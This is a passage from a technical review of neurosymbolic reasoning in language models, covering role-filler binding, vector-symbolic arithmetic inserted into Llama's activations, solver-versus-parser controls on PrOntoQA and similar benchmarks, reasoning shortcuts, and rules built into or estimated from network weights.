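| Italy, Hungary or Bulgaria | Italy, Hungary, Bulgaria, Austria, Nigeria |
| Romania | Romania, Mongolia, Spain |
| Belgium | Belgium, Spain |
| Egypt | Egypt, Austria |
| Ireland | Ireland, Nigeria |
| Argentina, Austria, Germany, Mongolia, Nigeria or Spain | The correct country only |

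Preferring the rule with the most colours would fix Romania, Belgium, Egypt and Ireland, but it wouldn't separate France from the Netherlands, or Italy from Hungary and Bulgaria. The 15 flags have 12 different sets of colours, so a system that knew the colours but not their order could get at most 12 countries right, or 80% of a test with the same number of trains from each country. Gemma scored 94% with ActivationReasoning, and both models got at least 90% of the trains right for each of the five countries whose flags share their colours with another.

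So the system must use the order of the colours, although the printed rules don't show how. Llama probably didn't supply the order, because without ActivationReasoning it got at most 10% right for any of the five, even with the flags in its prompt. More likely, the program uses the positions of the detected colours. ActivationReasoning stores a score for each concept at each token, so it could list the colours in the order they appear and compare that order with the flags.

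Rules can also state the order explicitly:

blue₁ ∧ white₂ ∧ red₃ → France

red₁ ∧ white₂ ∧ blue₃ → Netherlands

Here blue₁ means "the first car is blue". Rail2Country has eight colours and three positions, so encoding position this way takes 24 propositions instead of eight. The detector must then determine which car each colour belongs to. This is easy in Rail2Country, where the texts describe the first car first, but a text could also begin with the last car.

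### Roles

"Ann helps Bob" and "Bob helps Ann" contain the same three concepts, so a list of active concepts can't distinguish them. Word order would distinguish this pair, but "Bob is helped by Ann" mentions Bob first and still means that Ann helps Bob. A rule such as "if one person helps another, the second owes the first a favour" depends on who gives the help and who receives it. Helper and recipient are roles, and the people who occupy them are fillers. Binding means representing which filler has which role. Attributes must also be bound to objects, since "a red car and a blue truck" and "a blue car and a red truck" contain the same four concepts.

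One solution is a separate concept for each combination, such as Ann-as-helper and Bob-as-recipient. With 1,000 names and ten roles, this requires 10,000 concepts. This solution also fails when a text describes two events. "Ann helps Bob and Cleo helps Dan" has the same helpers and recipients as "Ann helps Dan and Cleo helps Bob". A separate concept for each whole statement would remove the ambiguity, but there are too many possible statements, as Chalmers points out.

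### Variables

Some rules apply to everyone in a group. One is the rule about cats that are good trackers, from the ProverQA problem about Snuggles. Helff and colleagues print it as

∀x (good_tracker(x) → (help_owner(x) ∧ receive_rewards(x)))

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and x is a variable, a placeholder for any individual. "Good_tracker" is a predicate, which becomes a true-or-false statement once a name replaces x. Logic with predicates and variables is called first-order logic. (The formula has no condition that x is a cat, so as printed it would also reward a dog.)

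Helff and colleagues define their system's reasoning in propositional logic, which has no variables. A propositional solver can still use the rule if someone first writes a copy for each individual, a step called grounding. The problem has four individuals, Snuggles, Karina, Kian and Aurelio, so the rule needs four copies. The first would be "if Snuggles-is-a-good-tracker, then Snuggles-helps-her-owner and Snuggles-receives-rewards". Each hyphenated phrase is a single symbol, and nothing in the logic connects the three symbols to the same cat.

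Grounding becomes expensive when a rule has several variables. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the example of grandparents:

∀x, y, z: Parent(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, z) → Grandparent(x, z)

With four people this rule has 4³ = 64 copies, and with 100 people it has a million. It has no copies for a person missing from the list. The rule also requires the same y in both conditions. The statements "Ann is Bob's parent" and "Cleo is Dan's parent" both contain the concept "parent" but don't establish that anyone is a grandparent, so detecting that concept alone isn't enough to determine whether the rule applies.

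Rocha and colleagues define variable binding as the ability to apply a variable to an individual new to the system. They illustrate its absence with models that learn a vector for each person in a family tree. Training adjusts the vectors until Alice + Parent ≈ Bob and Bob + Parent ≈ Charlie, so that adding Parent twice leads from Alice to her grandchild. This works only for people in the training data, because the model has no vectors for the members of a new family.

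They extend the criticism to large language models, where it is less convincing. A language model computes an activation for a name from its tokens and the surrounding text, so it doesn't need a stored vector for each individual. The language model studies they cite are also older than Canoğlu and Qara's near-perfect results on questions about invented creatures.

Rocha and colleagues accept that neural networks can bind variables and describe two that do. The first, ESBN, has a two-column memory, and the part of the network that learns the rule receives only the abstract keys in the first column, not the items in the second. It applies rules such as "same or different" almost perfectly to new items, though nobody has shown that it can chain relations, as the grandparent rule requires. The second, GraIL, labels each individual in a network of relationships by its place relative to the pair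 in question, so it can handle new people. The designers of both built in the separation between the rule and the individuals, whereas ordinary language models, if they bind variables, have to learn to do so in training.

### How language models represent roles

There is evidence that they do learn it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations have the structure of a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers. The sum of these tables over all the filler-role pairs represents the whole sentence.

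Suppose Ann is (2, 1), Bob is (5, 3), the helper role is (1, 0) and the recipient role is (0, 1). The sentence "Ann helps Bob", leaving out the verb, becomes

| | Helper | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | 2 | 5 |
| Second entry | 1 | 3 |

For "Ann helps Bob", the helper column contains Ann's vector and the recipient column contains Bob's. "Bob helps Ann" would swap the columns, whereas adding the two names' vectors would give (7, 4) for both sentences. Recovering a filler from its role is called unbinding, and here it only requires reading a column. In general, it requires multiplying the table by a suitable vector, which recovers the filler exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

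A network's activations won't have such a tidy layout, so McCoy and colleagues allow a matrix W and a list of constants b to rearrange the sum S of the tables:

h ≈ WS + b

Researchers choose the fillers and roles in advance, then train the vectors, W and b to approximate the network's activations. They test the approximation by substituting it for the real activation and checking whether the network still gives the right output.

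The first experiments used small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the imitation produced the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. When every letter had the same role, so that order was lost, the imitation did poorly. But the imitation without order worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Having more numbers to train doesn't alone explain the successes, because a scheme that based each letter's role on its two neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than the position scheme, which had 21.

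McCoy and colleagues then studied seven large language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For most of this they used the activation at the full stop, the first token at which the model has seen the entire sentence. They report that role-filler structure closely approximates the representations of all seven. They could also change a role. After an edit that moved "clever" from the subject to the object, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as though it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". By their equation, such an edit adds

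W(clever ⊗ (object adjective − subject adjective))

to the activation. A steering vector for "clever" alone couldn't specify whom the word describes.

In another test, the training sentences for the imitation contained the word "scientist" but never as the subject. The imitation still worked for sentences where "scientist" was the subject. This is evidence against the model storing a separate concept for every word in every role. If the model combines words and roles systematically, it needs only 1,010 vectors for 1,000 words and ten roles, instead of 10,000.

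In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. A role-filler equation accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B at the full stop. Linear probes could identify the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. They also show that such a probe does the same thing as unbinding, and that they can construct one from the fitted equation instead of training it separately. A solver could use the probe's output as the statement "the subject is the actor", which an ordinary "actor" feature doesn't provide.

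These experiments are of limited use for that purpose because the researchers already knew the roles. The sentences follow templates, and someone must specify in advance which word is the subject. A successful imitation may also contain distinctions the network doesn't make. For instance, roles based on a word's position from both ends can imitate a network that only tracks position from the left. Roles are also easier to find at the full stop after a simple sentence than in the middle of a long document, where one person may have dozens of them.

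### Arithmetic on bound digits

*Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a system that binds fillers to roles, computes with them and returns the result to the language model. It answers arithmetic questions such as "What is 842 mod 910?", where "mod" gives the remainder after division. The order of the numbers matters because 842 mod 910 is 842, while 910 mod 842 is 68.

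Tensor products grow quickly, since binding two vectors of 1,000 entries gives a million numbers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith instead use circular convolution, written ⊛, which returns a vector of the original length d:

(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ y₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎

The positions run from 0 to d − 1 and wrap around, so position −1 is the last one. For example, (5, 1, 2) ⊛ (0, 1, 0) = (2, 5, 1), which moves every entry one place to the right. To unbind, the system keeps the first entry of y in place, reverses the order of the rest, and convolves again. In the example, (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1), and (2, 5, 1) ⊛ (0, 0, 1) returns (5, 1, 2).

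Digits, place values and problem types each have a vector, as do the roles "first number" (n₁) and "second number" (n₂). The question about 842 and 910 becomes

x = n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2)
 + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0)
 + problem_type ⊛ modulo

To find the hundreds digit of the second number, the system unbinds x with n₂ and then with "hundreds". The result is approximately the vector for 9, with some noise from the other terms. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so the result is still more similar to 9 than to any other digit.

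The full system works on Llama-3.1-8B in five steps:

1. Llama reads the question, and the system takes the activation of the latest token just before layer 17.
2. A linear encoder, which is a single trained matrix, turns this activation into a vector with the structure of x.
3. The system unbinds the problem type and compares it with the types it knows, using the dot product as the measure of similarity. If the highest similarity is below 0.8, it does nothing and Llama continues as usual.
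4. Otherwise, it reads the digits and passes the two numbers to a Python function for that type of problem, then encodes the answer as a new symbolic vector.
5. A linear decoder turns this vector into an activation, and the system averages it with the original: h′ = 0.5 · h(decoder) + 0.5 · h(original).

Dhanraj and Eliasmith chose layer 17 because the encoder made the smallest errors there. They think earlier layers haven't gathered enough context, while in later layers other computations obscure the problem. The gate in step 3 depends on clear differences in similarity. For example, a modulo question had a similarity of 1.03 to the modulo type, while a question about integer division, which the system wasn't trained on, had a similarity of 0.57 to its closest match, which was also modulo.

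The Python functions have variables, so a single function handles every pair of three-digit numbers, including pairs that never appeared in training. A propositional solver would need a separate rule for each pair, which comes to about a million rules for each operation.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained the decoder in two rounds. In the first, it learned to turn symbolic vectors back into the activations that produced them. But those activations represent a question, and the system has to insert an answer. Later layers normally receive information about the problem at that point, so an activation that represents the solution can disrupt them. The second round therefore trained the decoder to increase the probability Llama gave to the correct answer. ActivationReasoning's hand-picked "True" and "False" vectors had no comparable training. Picking vectors by hand would also be laborious here,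 because the decoder has to convey any of about 1,000 possible answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The numbers have at most three digits, and for multiplication and least common multiples the answer is the last three digits of the result. The bitwise operations convert both numbers to binary and combine them digit by digit.

| Problem | Llama alone | With written reasoning | Fine-tuned with LoRA | With the symbolic system |
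|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 57.0 | 74.0 | 18.3 | 98.0 |
| Multiplication | 0.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.8 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 94.4 |
| Least common multiple | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 88.2 |
| Square modulo (x² mod y) | 3.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 | 65.3 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.0 | 3.0 | 20.3 | 92.3 |
| Bitwise XOR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 97.3 |
| Bitwise OR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 86.9 |
| Addition (not in training) | 100.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 | 99.7 |
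| Integer division (not in training) | 99.0 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 98.1 |

On the eight trained problem types, the system averages 90%, compared with 28% for written reasoning and 18% each for Llama alone and the fine-tuned model. The paper's headline figure, that the system solves 24.5 times as many problems as written reasoning and fine-tuning, is an average of the ratios for the separate problem types, so it depends heavily on the types where the other methods scored 1% or 2%.

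The fine-tuned model is also a poor comparison. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy from 57% to 18% on modulo, even though modulo was in the training data, and from 100% to 1% on addition. This suggests that the training went badly and that fine-tuning might do better if done well. A more informative comparison would let Llama call a calculator, which would also leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program.

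The small losses on addition and integer division probably occurred because the gate occasionally mistook an untrained problem for a trained one. If the Python functions are correct, the other errors must come from reading the problem or returning the answer. At layer 17, the system misread 1.5% of hundreds digits, 2.0% of tens digits and 1.0% of ones digits. If these errors were independent, it would read all six digits correctly in about 91% of problems. But it got 97.5% of multiplications right, and misreading a digit would usually change the product. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain problems or problem types.

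The failures on square modulo problems are harder to explain. Unless these problems account for most of the misread digits, many of the failures must occur after Python has computed the answer. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that Llama's own computation for these problems is more complicated, which would make it harder to insert an answer at a single layer. They propose trying several decoders at different layers.

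To get this accuracy, people have to specify the structure in advance. Dhanraj and Eliasmith decided that a question consists of two numbers and a problem type, and trained the encoder on questions for which they knew all three. They argue that SAEs are unsuitable for this kind of task because nothing guarantees that a feature will correspond to a single digit. They also say that their encoding can support new functions without retraining the probe. But the gate blocks problem types that don't resemble a trained one, so integer division would need more than a new Python function. Questions about who helped whom would need a new set of roles and new labelled examples.

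### Finding relations in a dictionary or adding them to the text

As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, SAE training doesn't reward recovering a particular structure, so an SAE won't necessarily discover the roles. It could satisfy the training objective with separate features for "doctor" and "lawyer", with a feature for "doctor as subject", or with a mixture. Some newer dictionaries describe activations with subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions, which lets a concept vary in more ways but doesn't by itself identify who did what.

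Zhang and McCoy instead start with the roles and fillers and use the fitted equation to construct an SAE, which performs comparably to an ordinary one in their tests. Role-filler structure is therefore compatible with sparse dictionaries. However, the researchers supplied the roles, so this doesn't show that an ordinary SAE would separate them in text where nobody had identified them beforehand.

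Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, proposes adding the roles to the text before the model reads it. His example has three people: Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob. The rule to learn is that if x insulted someone whom z likes, then z will take revenge on x. A program that analyses grammar and tracks who each pronoun refers to splits every relation in two, one part for each participant, and places the parts next to the names:

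| Name | Added tokens |
|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted¹ |
| Joe | Insulted², Likes² |
| Sue | Likes¹ |

Here Insulted¹ marks the person who gave the insult and Insulted² the person who received it. The rule's conditions are now four simple checks: one name has Insulted¹, another has both Insulted² and Likes², and a third has Likes¹. The two tokens next to Joe replace the shared variable, because they show that Bob insulted the person Sue likes. Valiant proves that such rules can be turned into ordinary Boolean formulas over the added tokens, and that these formulas predict correctly when no relation occurs more than once.

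The proof needs that restriction because splitting a relation discards the link between its two halves. Suppose the text also says that Joan likes Bill. Joan now has Likes¹, so she meets the same condition as Sue, and the formula predicts that she will also take revenge on Bob. The sentence about Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan has the same ambiguity. Valiant expects a trained model to learn something better than the formula, since training would penalise such mistakes. As a last resort, the system could make no predictions about relations in any passage where a relation occurs twice.

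In return, the encoding stays small. If each token in a 1,000-token text gets up to nine extra tokens, the text grows to at most 10,000 tokens. Recording whether a relation holds between each pair of tokens would take a million entries per relation. The scheme could also suit rules over features, since ActivationReasoning already records which concepts are active at which token. A detector for "receives the insult" that was active at the token "Joe" would serve the same purpose as Insulted². Valiant proposes using a grammar program to supply these labels, but he has not yet tested the scheme in a language model.

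## Which component does the reasoning

Helff and colleagues describe ActivationReasoning as "inferring logical conclusions within activation space". But the solver that draws those conclusions is an ordinary program working on a list of symbols. Whether the inference happens inside the model depends on what "inside" means, and people use the word in three ways:

- A solver reads the model's activations and steers its output. The solver's facts come from the model and its conclusion goes back there, but the solver makes the inference. ActivationReasoning works this way.
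- A derived result re-enters the computation, and later layers use it to work out something further. For example, a system might insert "Golden Gate Bridge", and the model might then name the strait under the bridge. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's arithmetic system goes part of the way. It inserts an answer at layer 17, but the later layers only have to write it down.
- The network's own weights carry out the rules, without a separate program.

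*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) calls a system "integrative" if the symbolic reasoning happens inside the neural network and "hybrid" if a separate solver does it. By this definition ActivationReasoning is hybrid, even though its solver gets its facts from activations. Its experiments don't test whether later layers can reason further from a conclusion, because the model only has to give a short answer.

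### The case for the solver

A sceptic could argue that the solver does all the reasoning in the PrOntoQA and ProverQA tests.

The comparison models receive the background facts as prose, such as "Each lempus is a vumpus", while ActivationReasoning's solver receives them as formal rules. On PrOntoQA, the detectors therefore have only one short sentence to process, such as "Alex is not fast". In the ProverQA problem about Snuggles, the solver is given the fact that she is a good tracker and the rule about good trackers, so the detectors only have to recognise the statement that she does not help her owner.

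Given correct rules and a correctly read question, the solver makes no mistakes on PrOntoQA, however long the chain. Forward chaining never derives a false conclusion from true rules, and it never misses a true one on PrOntoQA because every question needs only one kind of step, such as going from "All cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore". Saparov and He (2022) designed the dataset this way in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. This part of the argument is weaker for ProverQA, whose hard problems may need steps that simple forward chaining can't take.

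Saparov and He's program generates questions in the same form, such as "True or false: Fae is not herbivorous", whether the answer takes one hop or five, so longer chains don't make the question harder to read either.

Accuracy should therefore be about the same at every depth, whether a model reads the question or a person types it into the solver. ActivationReasoning's flat results come from the solver and are not evidence for or against the value of activations. How high the scores are does depend on the detectors and the steering.

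### Giving the rules to the language model

Helff and colleagues tried to make the inputs equal by giving instruction-tuned models the solver's rules as text, formatted as a Python dictionary. The table shows the percentage of PrOntoQA questions the models answered correctly.

| Model and input | 1 hop | 3 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prose | 71 | 60 | 59 |
| Llama, rules as text | 49 | 48 | 51 |
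| Gemma, prose | 77 | 58 | 55 |
| Gemma, rules as text | 49 | 48 | 48 |

This control makes it unlikely that ActivationReasoning does better merely because formal rules contain more information or are easier for a language model to use. The rules lowered one-hop accuracy by 22 points for Llama and 28 for Gemma. But because the models use the rules less well than prose, the control is a poor way to give them equal information. The models also seem to have answered without writing out their reasoning, since the paper lists written reasoning as a separate condition, used only with prose.

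The control replaces the solver with a language model, so it shows only that the solver applies the rules better than the language model does. It can't show whether the solver needs activations.

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison without using activations. They had language models translate problems into logic, then let either a theorem prover or the model itself work out the answer. With the prover, GPT-3.5 scored 96.4% and GPT-4 scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, another test of deduction from stated facts and rules. When the models had to work out the answer from their own formulas, they did no better than when they answered immediately, so the gain came from the prover rather than the notation.

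### Replacing the detectors with a parser

The missing control would keep ActivationReasoning's solver and rules but read the question directly from the text, then print the solver's answer. Simple string matching might be enough on PrOntoQA, because the program would have to find a name, a property from a known list and the word "not".

A parser could read the background facts as well. Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA's sentences so that a program can turn each one into exactly one logical form, and they used such a parser to check the proofs that language models wrote. *LAMBADA* (2022) describes PrOntoQA's language as less varied than ProofWriter's, with no conjunctions.

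A parser and solver should therefore score about 100% at every depth, while ActivationReasoning scores 94% to 96%. If so, the solver accounts for the whole improvement over guessing, and the detectors and steering together lower the score by about four to six percentage points.

Helff and colleagues don't report this control, but *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) tests something close to it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The system sorts questions into four types and answers the logic questions with a parser and a forward-chaining program, without the language model. The parser turns "Felix is a cat" into a fact and "All cats are animals" into a rule.

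The test had 100 questions, split equally among the four types. The system got 98.3% right overall and 93.3% right on word problems, the only type it normally sent to a language model. These figures imply that it answered every logic question correctly, though there were only about 25 of them and their wording was regular.

Sadhu and colleagues also gave the language model access to the same solvers and let it decide which one to call. This version scored 58.7% overall, compared with 78.0% for the original system when its language model could write only 30 tokens, which suggests that good solvers help little unless they receive the right question.

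### Language models as translators

Most text is too irregular for a simple parser. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, used a language model as the translator instead. The model receives a description of a logical notation and a few examples, then rewrites the problem as facts, rules and a query. For example, the rule that a light bulb glows when it is part of a complete circuit becomes

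Complete(Circuit, True) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb, True)

A solver works out the answer, and either a simple program or the language model puts it back into words. If the solver returns an error message, the model can revise its translation.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent, without revisions. When a translation wouldn't run, the system fell back on written reasoning.

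| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 5 hops | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter, up to 5 hops | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission questions) | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

The solver helped on four tests but not on PrOntoQA, where written reasoning was nearly perfect. All the PrOntoQA translations ran, and the solver is exact, so the wrong answers must come mainly from translations that didn't match the text. Error messages can't reveal such mistakes. On FOLIO, revision increased the share of translations that ran from 80% to 86%, but the accuracy of those translations didn't improve.

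Systems that use a solver can stay equally accurate as reasoning depth increases without reading any activations. GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect on ProofWriter at every depth from zero to five when it used a theorem prover, but no better than chance beyond one step when it wrote out its reasoning. StarCoder+, a smaller model, became somewhat less accurate at greater depths even with the prover, which Olausson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of translating larger problems. ActivationReasoning avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to translate the background facts.

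Translation was a serious obstacle for small models in 2023. In *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023), CodeLlama-13B successfully translated only 0.4% of PrOntoQA problems, although its instruction-tuned version translated 78%. The choice of notation can also matter, and *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) proposes choosing it separately for each problem.

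Chen found that a translator and solver scored 54.5% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 60.6% for written reasoning. Chen attributes the gap to the translation, because both methods gathered facts in the same way and the solver was exact. For example, the solver couldn't compare dates when one premise contained "1519" and another "16th century". But translation may not explain the whole gap, since a language model, unlike a solver, can guess correctly from incomplete facts.

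In a test on tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found that language models handled changes in wording well but were unstable when applying the law to new cases. Using the models as translators for a solver made the results more robust.

### Separating execution from checking

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tried to measure how much each component contributes. In their system, a language model reads the source text and proposes facts and if-then rules, and a gate checks whether the source supports them. The gate also rejects any proposed fact that should only follow from a rule, so the model can't insert the answer as a premise. A solver then derives the answer. If two separate readings of the text lead to different answers, the system gives no answer.

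One test had 240 legal questions that required two to four reasoning hops. In some, a link in the middle of the chain was missing, so the tempting conclusion didn't follow. For this test, the ban on inserting conclusions was only an instruction in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting refusals as errors.

| System | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
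|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| Language model with the relevant sources | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Logic-LM | 83.3 | 68.3 |
| One reading and a solver | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Two readings, restricted facts and a solver | 97.1 | 98.3 |

The solver improved on the best language-model baseline by 10.9 points. The extra controls slightly lowered accuracy, though the difference could be due to chance. With them, the system answered 233 questions without an error and declined the other seven.

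Li and colleagues conclude that execution accounts for most of the gain. But Logic-LM also uses a solver, and it did worse than written reasoning. The results probably differ because the language model has less to supply in CPUNeSy's legal test, where it only extracts basic facts from a story and the rules come from a stored set. In Logic-LM, the model normally has to translate the rules too. ActivationReasoning has the same advantage as CPUNeSy because its rules are also ready-made.

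Li and colleagues measured the effect of checking the source by taking pairs of contract readings that had led to the same answer and rechecking the facts behind them. For DeepSeek, this removed 63 of 252 wrong answers, along with 51 correct ones. For another model, Seed, it removed more correct answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128). The check can prevent unsupported answers but doesn't produce new correct ones.

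How much the whole system helps also depends on which model reads the text. On the legal questions, CPUNeSy did 7.9 points worse than the better language-model baseline with DeepSeek or Qwen2.5-72B as the reader. These models tended to make the same mistake in both readings, so requiring the two readings to agree didn't help.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A system can get the right answers even if its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasoning shortcut. It can arise when a network learns its concepts only from whether the final answers are correct.

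Their example is a self-driving car with the rule "if Pedestrian or Red light, then Stop". Suppose its Red light detector responds to both red lights and pedestrians, while its Pedestrian detector never responds. The car will stop whenever it should, so its decisions won't reveal the mistake. But suppose it later gets a rule for emergencies, "if Emergency and not Pedestrian, then Go":

| Scene | Pedestrian detector | Red light detector | Original rule | Emergency rule |
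|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, no pedestrian | false | true | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian, no red light | false | true | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

The original rule treats the two concepts in the same way, so correct decisions can't show which is which. Marconato and colleagues explain that the risk of shortcuts also depends on the variety of the training data, the kinds of function the network can learn and the training objective. Labels for the concepts themselves help prevent shortcuts but are often unavailable.

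ActivationReasoning is less vulnerable because it finds features using labelled examples of each concept. But its safety rules have the same form as the driving rule. If the Violence detector responded to a text about terrorism and the Terrorism detector didn't, the system would still correctly conclude Unsafe, but a new rule that applied only to terrorism would fail.

Misreadings can also go unnoticed on PrOntoQA. In the example about Alex, the solver derives both "not fast" and "not dull". If the detectors mistook "fast" for "dull", the system would still correctly answer "True". If misreadings led to the right answer half the time, an error rate of 5% could mean that the system misread up to 10% of the questions. Reporting how often the system identified the right property, as Helff and colleagues did for colours, would show how common misreadings are.

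### Where activations could help

PrOntoQA's fixed wording gives a parser an unusual advantage. Where wording varies, a program that searched for "red" would miss "painted like a tomato", while ActivationReasoning's selected features usually detect the colour.

Activations might also supply facts that a text leaves unstated. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read the book 'Walden'". The language model's translation didn't state that Harry was a person, so the prover couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. A "person" feature that was active on "Harry" could supply this fact, although absorption might leave the general feature inactive on some names.

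Detectors also don't require the model to generate a translation, so they can work with a base model that can't reliably write valid logic. They may also use less compute when a system has to check every text.

But Rail2Country isn't strong evidence for these advantages. It has only ten similes, so string matching with a list of ten phrases would find every colour. A stronger alternative is to have a language model read the text and list the colours for the solver. The instruction-tuned Llama could probably do this well, since with sampled reasoning it named the right country more often than ActivationReasoning did on Llama.

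A better test would use similes that were not used to select or tune the features. The same solver could receive the colours from string matching, from a language model's list or from SAE detectors, and print its answer in each case. We expect string matching to fail on the new similes. Comparing the results from the other two sources would show whether activations add anything to what the model can report in words.

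Activations have a clearer advantage when a rule is about the model rather than the text, such as whether the model took "bank" to mean a riverbank. A parser can't determine that from the prompt. But a detector for such a rule has to do more than find the information in the model's activations. Sawant and Krejčí point out that finding it there doesn't explain how the model uses it.

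## Rules that a network carries out in its own weights

A neural network can apply if-then rules without a separate solver if someone chooses its weights to do so. In the 1990s, two systems called KBANN and CILP translated whole sets of rules into networks. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, illustrate the method with the fact A and two rules:

- If A, then C.
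- If B, then C.

Each proposition has a neuron that outputs 1 for true and 0 for false. An extra neuron, h, connects A and B to C. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. With a bias of −1, the weighted inputs must therefore add up to at least 1 for the neuron to output 1.

| Neuron | Inputs (weights) | Bias | Outputs 1 when |
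|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | always |
| B | none | −1 | never |
| h | A (1), B (1) | −1 | A or B is 1 |
| C | h (1) | −1 | h is 1 |

Suppose only A is on at the start. The first update turns on h, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the second turns on C. A third update changes nothing, so the network has reached the same fixed point as forward chaining.

Changing the weights and biases produces other rules. With a bias of −2, h would require both A and B. A weight of −1 expresses "not", so a neuron with a weight of 1 from Bridge, −1 from USA and a bias of −1 applies the rule "if Bridge and not USA, then Abroad". If the network recomputes every conclusion at each update, it avoids the mistake that a simple forward chainer makes with this rule, because Abroad turns on before the network has derived USA but turns off again afterward.

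KBANN excluded rules that use "not" and rules that form a loop. CILP can handle loops by feeding its outputs back into its inputs, but some loops never settle. With the rule "if not A, then A", the neuron for A switches on and off forever.

These networks follow their rules by design, although further training can change the weights and erase the rules. Finding rules in a network that wasn't designed to follow them is harder. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that if people can interpret a network's states however they like, every network represents every possible set of rules. The meaning of each state therefore has to be established independently, for example by an SAE feature with a tested label. They also point out that proving a class of networks equivalent to a logic doesn't necessarily show how to translate a particular network into formulas.

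### Rules estimated from co-occurrence

An MLP layer in a language model works somewhat like the small network above, since its first half detects patterns and its second half writes the results into the activation. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Soundness-Aware Level*, looked for if-then rules among the features of seven models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They did this in five steps:

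1. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features across eight layers of each model, using 128,000 mathematics questions and the model's own answers.
2. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, labelled the features.
3. On 3,267 questions and answers, they estimated how often each feature followed from one or two others.
4. DeepSeek-R1 read the labels and classified each rule as strict (a necessary truth), plausible (a useful heuristic) or noise.
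5. They measured how differently the model treated the three classes.

The estimated probability of a rule with conditions P and conclusion Q is

p = (n(P, Q) + β) / (n(P) + 2β)

Here n(P) is the number of texts in which the conditions are active, and n(P, Q) is the number of those texts that count in favour of the rule. The constant β prevents overconfidence about rare conditions. With β = 1, a rule that succeeds in 90 of 100 texts gets 91/102 ≈ 0.89, and one that succeeds in its only text gets 2/3 instead of 1.

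Wu and colleagues want a rule's conditions to come before its conclusion, but they don't check the order directly. They count a text in favour of a rule if the conclusion is active and each condition is active in more layers than the conclusion. (The paper's pseudocode adds up tokens instead of layers.) A rule linking two features that were always active together, in the same number of layers, would therefore get a probability near zero. A feature active in many layers could also appear to imply one active in fewer layers that merely occurred in most of the same texts.

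These are three of the rules from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Conditions | Conclusion | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol "≡" and a variable called a | Equations ending in numerical results | 0.98 | Strict |
| A step such as "solve for x" and the word "which" | "Divide both sides" | 0.90 | Plausible |
| The start of a formula and a dollar sign that marks formulas | "According to the problem" | 0.29 | Noise |

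Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the strict rule is a regularity in mathematical writing, not a theorem. The classification is also unreliable. One of the researchers classified 60 rules and agreed with DeepSeek-R1 on only about 57% of them, and DeepSeek-R1 was particularly poor at identifying strict rules.

The Soundness-Aware Level (SAL) measures how well the probabilities separate the three classes. For each class y, ρ_y is a histogram of its rules' probabilities, and m is the average of the three histograms:

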